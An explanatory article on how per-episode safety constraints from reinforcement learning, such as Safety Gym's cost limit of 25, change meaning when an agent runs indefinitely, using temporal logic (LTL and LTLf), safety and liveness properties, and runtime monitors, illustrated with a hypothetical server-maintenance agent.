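# Per-episode constraints and agents that run indefinitely

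## What is a per-episode constraint, and what does the episode supply?

A per-episode constraint is a limit on what an AI agent may do during one episode, which is a run that begins from a set starting condition and ends in a reset after finitely many steps. Such constraints come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers use them to state and test safety requirements, such as a limit on how many steps of a run a robot may spend inside a danger zone. Some agents, however, do their real work in a continuing deployment, which is one uninterrupted run with no planned end and no reset. A limit written for episodes then has to apply to a run without them, and how well it does so depends on its form.

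As an example, take an agent that looks after a company's servers. Its developers test it in episodes of 1,000 steps and then leave it on. It has three rules to keep:

- Rule A: the disk must never be full.
- Rule B: every alert must eventually get an answer.
- Rule C: power use may exceed a cap in at most 25 of 1,000 steps.

### States, actions and resets

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings. For the server agent, this includes how full the disk is, which alerts are open and how much power the machines draw. It then picks an *action*, such as deleting old logs or shutting a machine down, using a rule called its *policy*. The surroundings move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well the task is going. This model is called a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible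 next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe a simple episodic model in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. Besides states, actions, probabilities and rewards, the model has a *horizon* H, the number of steps in an episode, and a fixed initial state. The agent starts every episode in that state and acts H times. Other models draw the starting state from a probability distribution instead. In both cases, the return to a starting condition between episodes is called the *reset*, and it usually clears the agent's memory too.

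Some tasks come in episodes by nature. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, gives the examples of plays of a game and trips through a maze. Other tasks, such as looking after servers, have no natural end. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the maintainers of a common interface for training environments, calls these two kinds episodic and continuing tasks. It also distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. *Termination* means the task itself has ended, as when a robot arrives at its goal. *Truncation* means a time limit from outside the task has cut the run short. The maintainers call truncation essential for training on continuing tasks.

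The distinction affects what the agent learns. A terminal state has a value of zero because nothing comes after it, but the learning algorithm should estimate and count the value of what would follow a truncated state. Many programmers overlooked this. In July 2022, the maintainers checked four top search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, and only one handled the two cases correctly. The server agent's 1,000th step is a truncation, because if the run went on, the disk would be just as full at step 1,001 and the open alerts would still be open.

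### Four ways to constrain an episode

Researchers state limits by adding costs to the model. A cost c(t) is a number for step t, separate from the reward, and in most benchmarks it is 1 if something unsafe happened at that step and 0 if not. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent seeks the highest expected reward among the policies that keep every cost within its limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard way to write safety requirements. They prefer it to subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, because a designer cannot work out beforehand what size of penalty gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

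**Expected total cost.** The most common form puts a limit d on the average total over an episode of T steps:

E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] ≤ d

The E stands for an average over everything random in the run, including the starting state. One policy might incur a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while another might incur 1,000 in one episode out of forty and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected total of 25. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise the measure because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring how many unsafe steps occur consecutively.

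**Probability of violation.** This form limits how often an episode goes badly wrong:

P(c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T) ≥ C) ≤ δ

Here C is the total that counts as a violation and δ is the share of episodes in which the designer will tolerate one. With 0-or-1 costs and C = 1, the formula limits the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step. A limit on the expected total only weakly limits the chance of a violation. If the expected total is 25, we can conclude in general only that the total reaches 100 in at most a quarter of episodes (by Markov's inequality).

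Authors also use "probability" for a different quantity. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up, includes an "episode probability constraint". Its formula compares the limit with the event at each step and adds up the differences. Leaving discounting aside, this limits the share of steps on which the event occurs, but does little to limit the chance that it occurs at least once. A limit of 2.5% in this sense would permit 25 bad steps in every 1,000-step episode. The two readings agree only when the limit is zero, which is how Ishihara and colleagues set it for contact between the robot's body and the floor.

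**A condition on every step.** Some requirements leave no room for a budget:

P(c(t) > 0 for some t ≤ T) = 0

Rule A has this form, with c(t) = 1 whenever the disk is full. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, write the condition over all steps t, with no T in it. They point out that because costs are never negative, the expected total can be zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. An algorithm built for expected costs can therefore target the strict condition if its limit is set to 0. They consider positive limits suitable for "soft" constraints such as wear or battery use, but a mistake where any violation is a catastrophe, such as a collision with a person. Ray and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the expected cost of the agent's next action must stay under a limit in each state separately.

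**A temporal rule judged at the end.** The last form concerns the order of events in a run. Write τ for the *trace*, the sequence of facts that hold at each step, and φ for a statement about it:

P(τ satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

Rule B is a constraint of this kind, where φ is the statement that every alert is later answered. Temporal logic can express such statements exactly. No single step breaks this rule on its own. An alert still open at step 400 doesn't violate it if the answer arrives at step 900, so whoever scores the episode has to wait for the last step before calling the alert neglected.

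In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the general pattern a trajectory-based constraint. It attaches a cost to the whole run, and that cost need not be a sum of per-step costs. If the cost is 1 for a trace that breaks φ and 0 otherwise, limiting its expected value to δ gives the formula above. They consider such constraints useful for episodes with a limited horizon. The standing-up robot is a simple case. Its pose must match the target to within a thousandth of a radian at the joints and a millimetre at the knees at the final step T, but its earlier poses are unconstrained. The policy also takes as input the number of steps since the task began, which gives the robot a clock.

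Rule C limits a total, with c(t) = 1 whenever power use is over the cap. Taken literally, "at most 25" applies to every run, which makes the rule a probability constraint with C = 26 and δ = 0. Benchmarks use a looser version that limits only the expected total, with d = 25 and T = 1,000.

### The customary limit of 25

Those two numbers come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks released by Ray and colleagues in which robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In all their experiments with constraints, they set d = 25 and every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the limit corresponds to a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025 per step. The environments report costs but contain no limit, which Ray and colleagues treat as a setting for the human designer to choose by hand.

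*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, kept the cost limit of 25 for all of its constrained algorithms. In one of the easier tasks, a simple robot steers towards goals among hazards. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, averaged a cost of 48.20 per episode there. Of two algorithms that raise or lower a penalty on cost during training, one averaged 22.87, within the limit, and the other averaged 37.62. These are averages over test episodes, so even the algorithm that met the limit may have gone well over 25 in some of them.

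However, how strict a limit of 25 is depends on the episode length. The documentation page for Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task says that episodes end after 1,000 steps, while Safety-Gymnasium ends Circle episodes after 500. The limit therefore allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5% of steps in Goal and 5% in Circle.

The cost that Ji and colleagues define also differs from the cost they report. They define it as a discounted sum over an endless run, so later steps count for less and less. With their discount factor of 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step could never add up to more than 100. Yet they report an average of 943.57 for PPO on a task where a four-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit. The reported figure must therefore be an undiscounted count over the episode, and the limit of 25 in their results applies to that count.

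### What the episode supplies

The four formulas get part of their meaning from the episodic setup. T marks an end, the averages and probabilities run over a particular set of starting states, and the sum starts from zero at step 1. In practice, an episode supplies four things that nobody writes into the rule.

One thing the episode supplies is a time to judge the agent. At step T the totals are final and the trace is complete, so a tester can say whether the agent kept Rule B. The robot's pose rule applies only at this step. Without a last step, an open alert never becomes a neglected one.

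The episode also supplies a clean starting state. Safety Gym rearranges its hazards and goals at random before each episode, drawing the layouts from a distribution that the designers picked. Results from such tests apply to runs that begin in those states. The server agent might typically start with a half-empty disk and no open alerts, and any mess it has made by step 1,000 is cleared before the next test. Without resets, the agent has to continue from whatever state its own actions have produced, which may be one that no test began from.

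The episode also supplies a fresh budget. In the example code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide, the program resets the environment, sets the episode's cost to zero and starts a loop of up to 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues study agents that must not do much worse than an existing policy while they learn. Most earlier methods applied that limit to the sum over all episodes so far, so an algorithm could play safe at first and use the allowance it had built up for risky experiments later. Li and colleagues prevent this by applying the limit to each episode separately. They justify the choice by arguing that an episode is a whole run with a physical meaning, such as a robot's walk from a starting point to an end point. The server agent's 1,000 steps have no such meaning, as the testers could equally have chosen 500. If the count never resets, either Rule C allows only 25 steps over the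 cap in total, or someone must say which 1,000 steps it refers to.

Finally, an episode limits the agent's exposure to risk. Suppose the disk has a 1 in 100,000 chance of filling up at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or just under 1%, so a tester who tolerates one bad episode in a hundred would let the agent pass. The chance is this small largely because the horizon limits the agent to 1,000 steps. Without an end, the number of occasions for failure has no upper limit, and a small risk per step no longer guarantees a small risk for the run.

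## Does a rule mean the same on a finite run as on an endless one?

Some rules mean the same on finite and endless runs, but others change meaning even when their wording stays the same. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets us write a rule once and interpret it on both kinds of run. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, and its formulas are true or false of infinite traces. Researchers in planning and business software later applied the same formulas to runs that stop. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, call this finite version LTLf. They remarked that AI researchers had hardly discussed how the two versions differ, and found that some familiar formulas change their meaning completely.

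### One syntax, two readings

LTL starts from *propositions*, which are facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the disk is full". LTL and LTLf have the same grammar for combining them:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here a is any proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X φ is "next φ" and φ U ψ is "φ until ψ". The other common operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", or F φ, is short for true U φ, and "always φ", or G φ, is short for ¬F ¬φ. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual definitions. Two of the server agent's rules are easy to write this way:

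- Rule A: G ¬full
- Rule B: G (alert → F answer)

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. Propositions, "not" and "and" work in the obvious way at each step, so only two clauses need care. Let T be the last step of a finite trace.

- **Next.** On an infinite trace, X φ holds at step t if φ holds at step t + 1. On a finite trace, t must also be smaller than T.
- **Until.** φ U ψ holds at step t if ψ holds at some step k, with k ≥ t, and φ holds at every step from t up to but not including k. On a finite trace, k can be at most T.

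Since k may equal t, "eventually" includes the present, so an answer in the same step as the alert counts. The two semantics differ only in the requirement that the next step, or the awaited event, lie within the trace. All the differences below follow from that requirement.

The first effect is that X φ is false at the last step for every φ, even for the formula "true", because no next step exists. The formula ¬X true therefore holds only at the last step, and De Giacomo and Vardi use it to define a proposition called *last*, which is never true on an infinite trace.

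LTLf also needs a second kind of "next". The *weak next*, N φ, is short for ¬X ¬φ and holds if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. The ordinary X is called the *strong next*. Suppose the company tightens Rule B so that the agent must answer each alert one step later. The tester can write this as G (alert → X answer) or as G (alert → N answer). If an alert arrives at step 1,000, the last step of an episode, the agent has no chance to answer, so it breaks the strong version but keeps the weak one. On an endless run X and N mean the same, so the tester has to choose between them only because the episode ends.

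In the extreme case, a formula can hold on every infinite trace and no finite one, or the reverse. G X true means that there is always a next step, so it holds only on infinite traces. F last means that the trace eventually reaches a last step, so it holds only on finite ones.

### "Infinitely often" and the last step

Suppose the company wants the agent to keep making backups for as long as it runs. In LTL this is GF backup. At every step, a backup must be happening now or still lie ahead, so backups must occur infinitely often. The reversed formula, FG backup, is stronger because it requires a backup at every step from some point on. An agent that makes a backup at every odd step forever satisfies GF backup but violates FG backup.

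On a finite trace, the two formulas are equivalent, because each holds exactly when a backup happens at the last step, T. GF backup requires a backup at or after every step. For step T, that backup can only be at T itself, and a backup at T also meets the requirement for every earlier step. FG backup requires an unbroken run of backups that lasts until the end. Any such run includes T, and a backup at T alone is enough. The agent that makes backups at odd steps therefore satisfies both formulas in an episode of 999 steps and neither in an episode of 1,000.

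This makes GF backup useless as a test of the intended behaviour. In a 1,000-step run, an agent that backs up only at the last step passes, while one that backs up at every step except the last fails. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting "always" and "eventually" is not meaningful in LTLf.

| Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace |
|---|---|---|
| F a | a at some step | a at some step up to the last |
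| G a | a at every step | a at every step up to the last |
| GF a | a at infinitely many steps | a at the last step |
| FG a | a at all steps from some point on | a at the last step |
| G (a → F b) | after each a, a b at the same step or later | the same, with the b no later than the last step |

*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) gives more examples of this collapse. FG (a ∨ b) and FG a ∨ FG b are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones. Let a mean that server 1 is up and b that server 2 is up. If the servers take turns forever, one is always up, so the first formula holds, but neither stays up for good, so the second fails. In an episode that ends, both formulas require only that at least one server is up at the last step.

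In another of their examples, about peer review, the formula requires each reviewer to reach a point after which every submission they review eventually gets an evaluation. On a finite trace, it requires only that the submissions a reviewer has at the last step get their evaluations at that step.

Rule B avoids the collapse because an "if … then" separates its "always" from its "eventually". De Giacomo and Vardi give this form as one that stays meaningful on finite traces. Still, whether a trace satisfies the rule depends heavily on where the episode ends. A four-step trace with an alert at step 1, an answer at step 3 and another alert at step 4 violates Rule B in LTLf. If an answer follows at step 5 and no more alerts arrive, the longer trace satisfies it. The formula also has only one proposition for all answers, so a single answer at step 1,000 counts as answering every alert since step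 1. A more faithful version has to name the alerts, which requires a richer logic than LTL.

### A rule that no episode can satisfy

In the cases so far, the finite reading of a rule was too weak or depended on where the run stopped. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a formula that many endless runs satisfy and no finite run can:

F a ∧ G (a → F b) ∧ G (b → F a) ∧ G (¬a ∨ ¬b)

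Let a mean that the agent restarts server 1, and b that it restarts server 2. The formula then describes an ordinary maintenance rota in which the agent must restart server 1 at some point, follow each restart of one server with a later restart of the other, and never restart both in the same step. On an endless run, the agent can satisfy the formula by alternating between the servers.

Now suppose a finite trace satisfied the formula. Since a occurs at least once, there is a last step at which either server restarts. If server 1 restarts at that step, server 2 must restart then or later. No restart comes later, so both servers restart at once, which the final clause forbids. The same argument applies if server 2 restarts at that step. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable in LTLf, for episodes of any length. A tester who checked the rota at the end of each episode would have to fail every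 agent, including one that would follow it perfectly for years.

The automata that software uses to check such formulas also differ. For infinite traces, software usually uses a *Büchi automaton*, which has finitely many states and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the rota. The automaton stays in the first state until a occurs and in the second until b occurs, then enters the third, accepting state, and the cycle repeats. It therefore visits the accepting state infinitely often only if both restarts keep happening. An ordinary finite automaton instead accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. The correct finite automaton for the rota has a single state and accepts no traces.

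Treating the Büchi automaton's accepting states as final states gives the wrong answer on some finite runs. The resulting automaton would accept the two-step trace "restart server 1, restart server 2", although the restart of server 2 requires another restart of server 1, which never happens. De Giacomo and colleagues found this shortcut in work on planning, including an account of the trajectory constraints in PDDL 3.0, the standard language for describing planning problems.

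In *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) point out that finite automata are easy to minimise, whereas Büchi automata are notoriously hard to make deterministic. They therefore translate LTL into LTLf+, which describes infinite traces by stating on which prefixes an LTLf formula must hold. This lets them do most of the computation with finite automata and still preserve the formula's meaning on infinite traces, whereas reading the original formula on a finite trace does not preserve that meaning.

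### Padding a finite trace

People who model business processes had long moved between the two readings without much trouble. DECLARE, a language for such models, describes a process with rules about its tasks, such as "after each order, send an invoice". Its users assume that every process eventually stops, but they took many rule patterns from a catalogue for infinite traces. In 2006 van der Aalst and Pesic suggested adding an invisible activity that marks the end of the process and then repeats forever, so that software built for infinite traces could handle processes that stop.

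De Giacomo and colleagues showed that this does not work for all formulas, and worked out when it does. Their construction adds a new proposition, *end*, and requires three things of the infinite trace:

- *end* eventually becomes true (F end).
- Once true, it stays true: G (end → X end).
- While it is true, all other propositions are false.

Every trace of this form is a finite trace padded with an infinite tail in which nothing happens. A formula is *insensitive to infiniteness* if, for every finite trace, it has the same truth value on that trace and on its padded version.

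To test a formula for this property, they first define a translation f that carries the finite meaning over to the padded trace:

- f(a) = a
- f(¬φ) = ¬f(φ)
- f(φ ∧ ψ) = f(φ) ∧ f(ψ)
- f(X φ) = X (f(φ) ∧ ¬end)
- f(φ U ψ) = f(φ) U (f(ψ) ∧ ¬end)

The added ¬end ensures that the next step, or the awaited event, comes before the padding starts. For the abbreviations, this gives f(F φ) = F (f(φ) ∧ ¬end) and f(G φ) = G (f(φ) ∨ end). For every formula φ, a finite trace satisfies φ exactly when its padded version satisfies f(φ). An insensitive formula is one that doesn't need the translation. By their Theorem 4, φ is insensitive if and only if the three conditions on *end* imply, on all infinite traces, that φ and f(φ) are equivalent. Any program that decides whether an LTL formula is valid can check this.

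For Rule B, the translation is G ((alert → F (answer ∧ ¬end)) ∨ end). On a padded trace, no answers happen during the padding, so "∧ ¬end" changes nothing. No alerts happen there either, so "∨ end" changes nothing. The translated formula is therefore equivalent to the original, which makes Rule B insensitive.

"Always a", written G a, fails the test. Its translation is G (a ∨ end). If a holds at every step of a finite trace, the trace satisfies G a and its padded version satisfies G (a ∨ end). But the padded version violates G a, because a becomes false when the padding starts. G a requires a to hold forever on an infinite trace, but only until the end of a finite one.

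Whether Rule A is sensitive therefore depends on how it is written. G ¬full is insensitive, because *full* is false in the padding. G free, where *free* means "the disk has free space", is sensitive, because *free* is also false in the padding. Yet the two formulas express the same rule about a real disk. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2019), in *Do You Need Infinite Time?*, state that for a single proposition P, F P and G ¬P are insensitive, while G P and F ¬P are not. For example, "eventually no alert is open" has the form F ¬P. An agent with an open alert at every step of its episode violates it, but the padded trace satisfies it because no alert is open in the padding.

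De Giacomo and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to apply their test to 18 DECLARE patterns, and reported that all but one are insensitive. Rule B has the form of the pattern they call *response*. The exception is *negation chain succession*, which is meant to prevent task b from coming immediately after task a. Its formula is G (a → X ¬b). (The published table has "if and only if" in place of the arrow, but the arrow fits the description and their example.) On a finite trace, the strong next requires some step to follow each a, so the formula unintentionally prevents a from being the last task of the process. Replacing X with N fixes this.

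The same problem affects two patterns that the table lists as insensitive. *Alternate precedence* allows each b only if an a has occurred since the previous b, and *alternate succession* includes the same condition. As printed, both contain the clause G (b → X (¬b W a)), where "¬b W a" means that b stays false until a occurs, or forever. The two-step trace "a, then b" breaks this clause because no step follows b, while its padded version satisfies it. With a weak next, both patterns are insensitive. The finding that there is one exception is therefore right for the patterns as people understand them, but not for every formula as printed.

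If φ and ψ are insensitive, so are ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ. But putting a temporal operator in front of an insensitive formula can make it sensitive. For example, F ¬P is sensitive even though ¬P is insensitive. For planning constraints, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest adding a guard to each condition that requires at least one of the listed facts about the world to be true. This makes the condition false in the padding. They report that every PDDL 3.0 trajectory constraint then becomes insensitive except "always", which would need its condition to stay true in the padding.

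### Why the padding is not a deployment

The definition of "insensitive to infiniteness" compares a finite trace with only one infinite trace, in which everything stops after step T. This is much narrower than "means the same on finite and endless runs". It suits business processes, which are supposed to end. A server agent that stays on after its tests will follow one of the infinitely many other continuations, which the definition does not cover.

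Under Rule B, a finite run can pass when the endless run fails, or fail when the endless run passes. If the agent has answered all alerts by step 1,000, it passes in LTLf and on the padded trace. It still breaks Rule B in deployment if an alert arrives at step 1,001 and it never answers. If an alert is still open at step 1,000, the agent fails in LTLf and on the padded trace, where no answer can come. But the endless run satisfies Rule B if the agent answers that alert at step 1,005 and deals with all later ones.

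The restart rota is an even clearer case. De Giacomo and colleagues mention that it, too, is insensitive. It is false on every finite trace. It is also false on every padded trace, because restarts stop when the padding begins, so the truth values agree as the definition requires. But an agent that alternates its restarts forever satisfies the rota.

Another way to pad a finite trace is to repeat its last step forever, which Bauer and Haslum (2010) studied. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this suitable when propositions describe the state of the world, but find their own padding, in which nothing more happens, more natural when propositions describe actions. The server agent's rules contain both kinds of proposition. Repeating the last step would reasonably keep the disk at its final level, but it would also make an alert at step 1,000 occur again at every later step.

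Artale and colleagues proved that any formula without "next" has the same truth value on a finite trace as on the infinite trace that repeats its last step forever. This explains why "infinitely often" means only "at the last step" on a finite trace. If the world froze at step 1,000, backups would happen infinitely often exactly when one was happening at that step. So for formulas without "next", scoring an episode in LTLf amounts to assuming that the server room will stay forever as it was at the last step, which is a poor assumption about a machine that someone is about to leave running.

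### Conditions on all continuations and prefixes

A guarantee for deployment would have to relate a finite trace to its other continuations as well. Artale and colleagues define four conditions of this kind. The first two start from a finite trace:

- F∃: a finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when *some* infinite continuation does.
- F∀: a finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when *every* infinite continuation does.

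The other two start from an infinite trace and look back at its prefixes:

- I∃: an infinite trace satisfies the formula exactly when *some* prefix does.
- I∀: an infinite trace satisfies the formula exactly when *every* prefix does.

Rule A, written as G ¬full, satisfies both F∃ and I∀. By I∀, a deployment keeps Rule A exactly when all its finite prefixes do. Rules whose every violation shows up in a finite prefix are called *safety properties*. F∃ guarantees only that if the disk has not filled up by step 1,000, there is some continuation in which it never does. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow that continuation.

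A one-off task such as "complete a first backup", or F backup, meets F∀ and I∃ instead. Once the backup has happened, no continuation can change that, so a run that passes in one episode still passes however long it continues.

Rule B meets none of the four conditions. A finite trace with an open alert violates it even though some continuations satisfy it, which rules out F∃. A finite trace with no open alerts satisfies it even though some continuations don't, which rules out F∀. An endless run that satisfies the rule can have prefixes that end while an alert is open, so I∀ fails. An endless run that violates the rule can have a prefix with no alerts, which satisfies it, so I∃ fails.

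Rule C needs a longer formula. DECLARE has a pattern for "at most once", which with the right "next" is ¬F (over ∧ X F over), where *over* means that power use exceeds the cap. Extending the nesting until the part after ¬ describes 26 occurrences gives "at most 25 times". Like Rule A, this formula meets F∃ and I∀, so its logical meaning carries over to an endless run. There it allows only 25 steps over the cap in the whole run, because nothing in the formula resets the count.

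Artale and colleagues use the conditions mainly to find out when formulas equivalent on one kind of trace are also equivalent on the other, which matters to anyone who simplifies a rule before checking it. They consider formulas that omit "next" and use negation only directly in front of propositions. If two such formulas both use only operators of the "eventually" type, or both use only operators of the "always" type, they are equivalent on finite traces exactly when they are equivalent on infinite ones. This can fail when a formula mixes the types, as with GF a and FG a. Any rule without "next" that can be kept on some finite trace can also be kept on some infinite trace, since one can repeat the last step. The restart rota is a counterexample to the converse.

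### Naming the alerts

Their results also cover *first-order* temporal logic, in which formulas can refer to individual objects and contain "for all x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x). In this logic, Rule B can require a separate answer to each alert:

∀x G (raised(x) → F answered(x))

Insensitivity extends to such formulas, with a test that corresponds to Theorem 4. Artale and colleagues proved that an insensitive formula stays insensitive when ∃x or ∀x is added in front, so the version with named alerts is insensitive too. Bounding the length of the run also makes reasoning easier. For several well-studied fragments of the logic, deciding whether some finite trace satisfies a formula is ExpSpace-complete. With a bound on the number of steps, the complexity falls to NExpTime, which is no larger than ExpSpace and probably smaller.

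However, an endless run can contain infinitely many objects, which creates another difference between finite and infinite traces. Without quantifiers, F P meets condition I∃ because if P ever happens, some prefix already contains it. Artale and colleagues show that ∀x F P(x) does not meet it. Suppose there are infinitely many objects, and P is true of the first only at step 1, of the second only at step 2, and so on. On the infinite trace, P is true of every object at some step, but no prefix is long enough to include all those steps. The negation, ∃x G ¬P(x), means that P is never true of some object, so it holds on every prefix but not on the whole run.

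A continuing deployment has the same structure if alerts never stop arriving. Suppose a new alert arrives at every step and the agent answers each one exactly one step later. On the endless run, the agent satisfies the rule with named alerts. But it fails that rule in every finite episode, because the alert from the last step is still open when the run stops. With the simpler formula G (alert → F answer), the same agent passes every episode of at least two steps, because it answers the previous alert at the last step and the formula doesn't specify which alert an answer must address.

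## Which rules can be judged while the agent is still running?

Once the company leaves the server agent on, anyone checking its rules has only the trace so far. Such a prefix can show that some rules have been broken or that others have been satisfied, but no prefix, however long, can settle the rest. Computer scientists worked out most of this in the 1980s, because operating systems and industrial controllers also run without a planned end.

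### Safety and liveness

In 1977, Leslie Lamport divided the requirements on a program into two kinds. A safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property means that some "good thing" eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy the rule.

- P is a *safety property* if every infinite trace outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P.
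- P is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has some infinite continuation in P.

The bad thing in a safety property cannot be remedied later, and an observer can identify the step at which it happened. The good thing in a liveness property can be a single event or an infinite series of events, such as backups that never stop.

Rule A is a safety property, and so is Rule C if it limits the whole run, since the 26th step over the cap permanently violates it. Rule B is a liveness property because any finite run, however many alerts it leaves open, can be extended to satisfy it. The extension is an endless trace in which the agent answers at the next step and no more alerts arrive. Alpern and Schneider's example of this kind of rule is "guaranteed service", where every request for service eventually succeeds.

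The continuation only has to be a possible sequence of facts, even if this agent could not produce it. For example, if the agent has deleted the only program that can answer alerts, an answer still counts as possible.

Alpern and Schneider also considered a stricter definition, under which a trace that satisfies the rule must still satisfy it after any finite prefix is added. "Backups never stop" meets this condition because earlier events make no difference to it. Rule B fails the condition because a quiet trace with no alerts and no answers satisfies the rule, but the same trace placed after an open alert violates it. They rejected the stricter definition because it would exclude rules like Rule B, which they regard as clear cases of liveness.

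Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the agent must make a backup and must not delete any logs before the first one, written ¬delete U backup. An early deletion breaks the rule permanently, so it is not a liveness property. But an agent that never deletes anything and never makes a backup also breaks the rule, and this can't be established from any finite prefix, so it is not a safety property.

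Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P, and let L be the set of all traces except those that are in S but not in P. A trace is then in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

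For the backup rule, S is the rule that no deletion comes before the first backup, and L is the rule that a deletion or a backup eventually happens. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed how to compute the two parts from a deterministic Büchi automaton for the rule. Both constructions first remove all states from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state. Making all the remaining states accepting gives the safety part. Instead sending every missing transition to a new accepting state that the automaton never leaves gives the liveness part.

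Proving a safety property means showing that it holds at the start and that no action breaks it. Proving a liveness property means finding a quantity that measures the distance to the required outcome and showing that it keeps shrinking. If the agent must eventually get to an alert, for example, the quantity could be the number of tasks it must finish first. Such a proof requires knowing how the agent works, and a record of its behaviour so far is not enough.

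How one splits a rule also matters. Alpern and Schneider proved that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Rule A, for example, is equivalent to the following pair:

- Either the disk is never full, or from some point on the agent makes a backup at every step.
- Either the disk is never full, or from some point on the agent makes no backups.

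If the disk is ever full, the trace would have to satisfy the second halves of both rules, which is impossible. But no finite run violates either rule on its own, so someone who checked the two separately would never notice the full disk.

### The safety-progress hierarchy

"Make a first backup" and "keep making backups" are both liveness properties, but a finite run can settle only the former. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives a finer classification. It defines rules for infinite traces by how many of their finite prefixes must meet a given condition: all, at least one, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. Two larger classes contain combinations of these rules formed with "and", "or" and "not".

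| Class | Prefixes that must meet the condition | Example for the server agent | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | the disk is never full (Rule A) | G ¬full |
| Guarantee | at least one | the agent makes a first backup | F backup |
| Obligation | combinations of safety and guarantee | the disk is never full, or the agent calls an engineer at some point | G ¬full ∨ F call |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | backups never stop | GF backup |
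| Persistence | all but finitely many | after a settling-in period, power use stays under the cap | FG ¬over |
| Reactivity | combinations of recurrence and persistence | if the network keeps coming back, backups never stop | GF network → GF backup |

Rule B is a recurrence property. In its simple form, where one answer deals with all earlier alerts, it holds exactly when infinitely many prefixes end with no alert open. If the agent answers infinitely often, every prefix that ends with an answer has no alert open. If the agent stops answering, Rule B requires that alerts have stopped too, so every later prefix ends with no alert open.

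Every safety property is also a recurrence property. A violation is permanent, so if infinitely many prefixes are free of violations, all of them are. Negation turns safety properties into guarantee properties and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa. For example, negating the safety property "the disk is never full" gives the guarantee property "the disk is full at some point".

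Manna and Pnueli suggest using the classes as a checklist for missing rules. In their example, if the only rule is that two processes must never use a shared resource at once, a program that never lets any process use the resource satisfies it. The server agent could likewise keep Rule A by refusing to store anything, and only a rule from another class would exclude that. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, automates the classification with a function that takes a formula and returns its class in the hierarchy.

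### What a monitor can report

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace step by step and gives a verdict on a rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that a monitor with only the verdicts "true" and "false" is misleading, because it has to choose one even when the matter is still open. They use three verdicts for a finite trace:

- *True*, if every infinite continuation satisfies the rule.
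- *False*, if no infinite continuation satisfies it.
- *Inconclusive*, or not yet known, in all other cases.

The verdicts "true" and "false" are final, because extending a trace only rules out continuations. The table below shows the verdicts for a five-step trace, with a question mark for "not yet known". For comparison, the last column shows Rule B's truth value in LTLf, which treats each step as the end of the run.

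| Step | Events | Rule A | ¬delete U backup | Rule B | Rule B in LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alert | ? | ? | ? | false |
| 2 | none | ? | ? | ? | false |
| 3 | answer | ? | ? | ? | true |
| 4 | backup | ? | true | ? | true |
| 5 | disk full, alert | false | true | ? | false |

At step 4, the agent makes its first backup and has deleted nothing, so the backup rule is true no matter what the agent does later. At step 5, the disk is full, so Rule A is false. If the disk had never filled up, the verdict on Rule A would have stayed "not yet known" for as long as the agent ran. A monitor can therefore catch every violation of Rule A but never confirm that the agent will always follow it.

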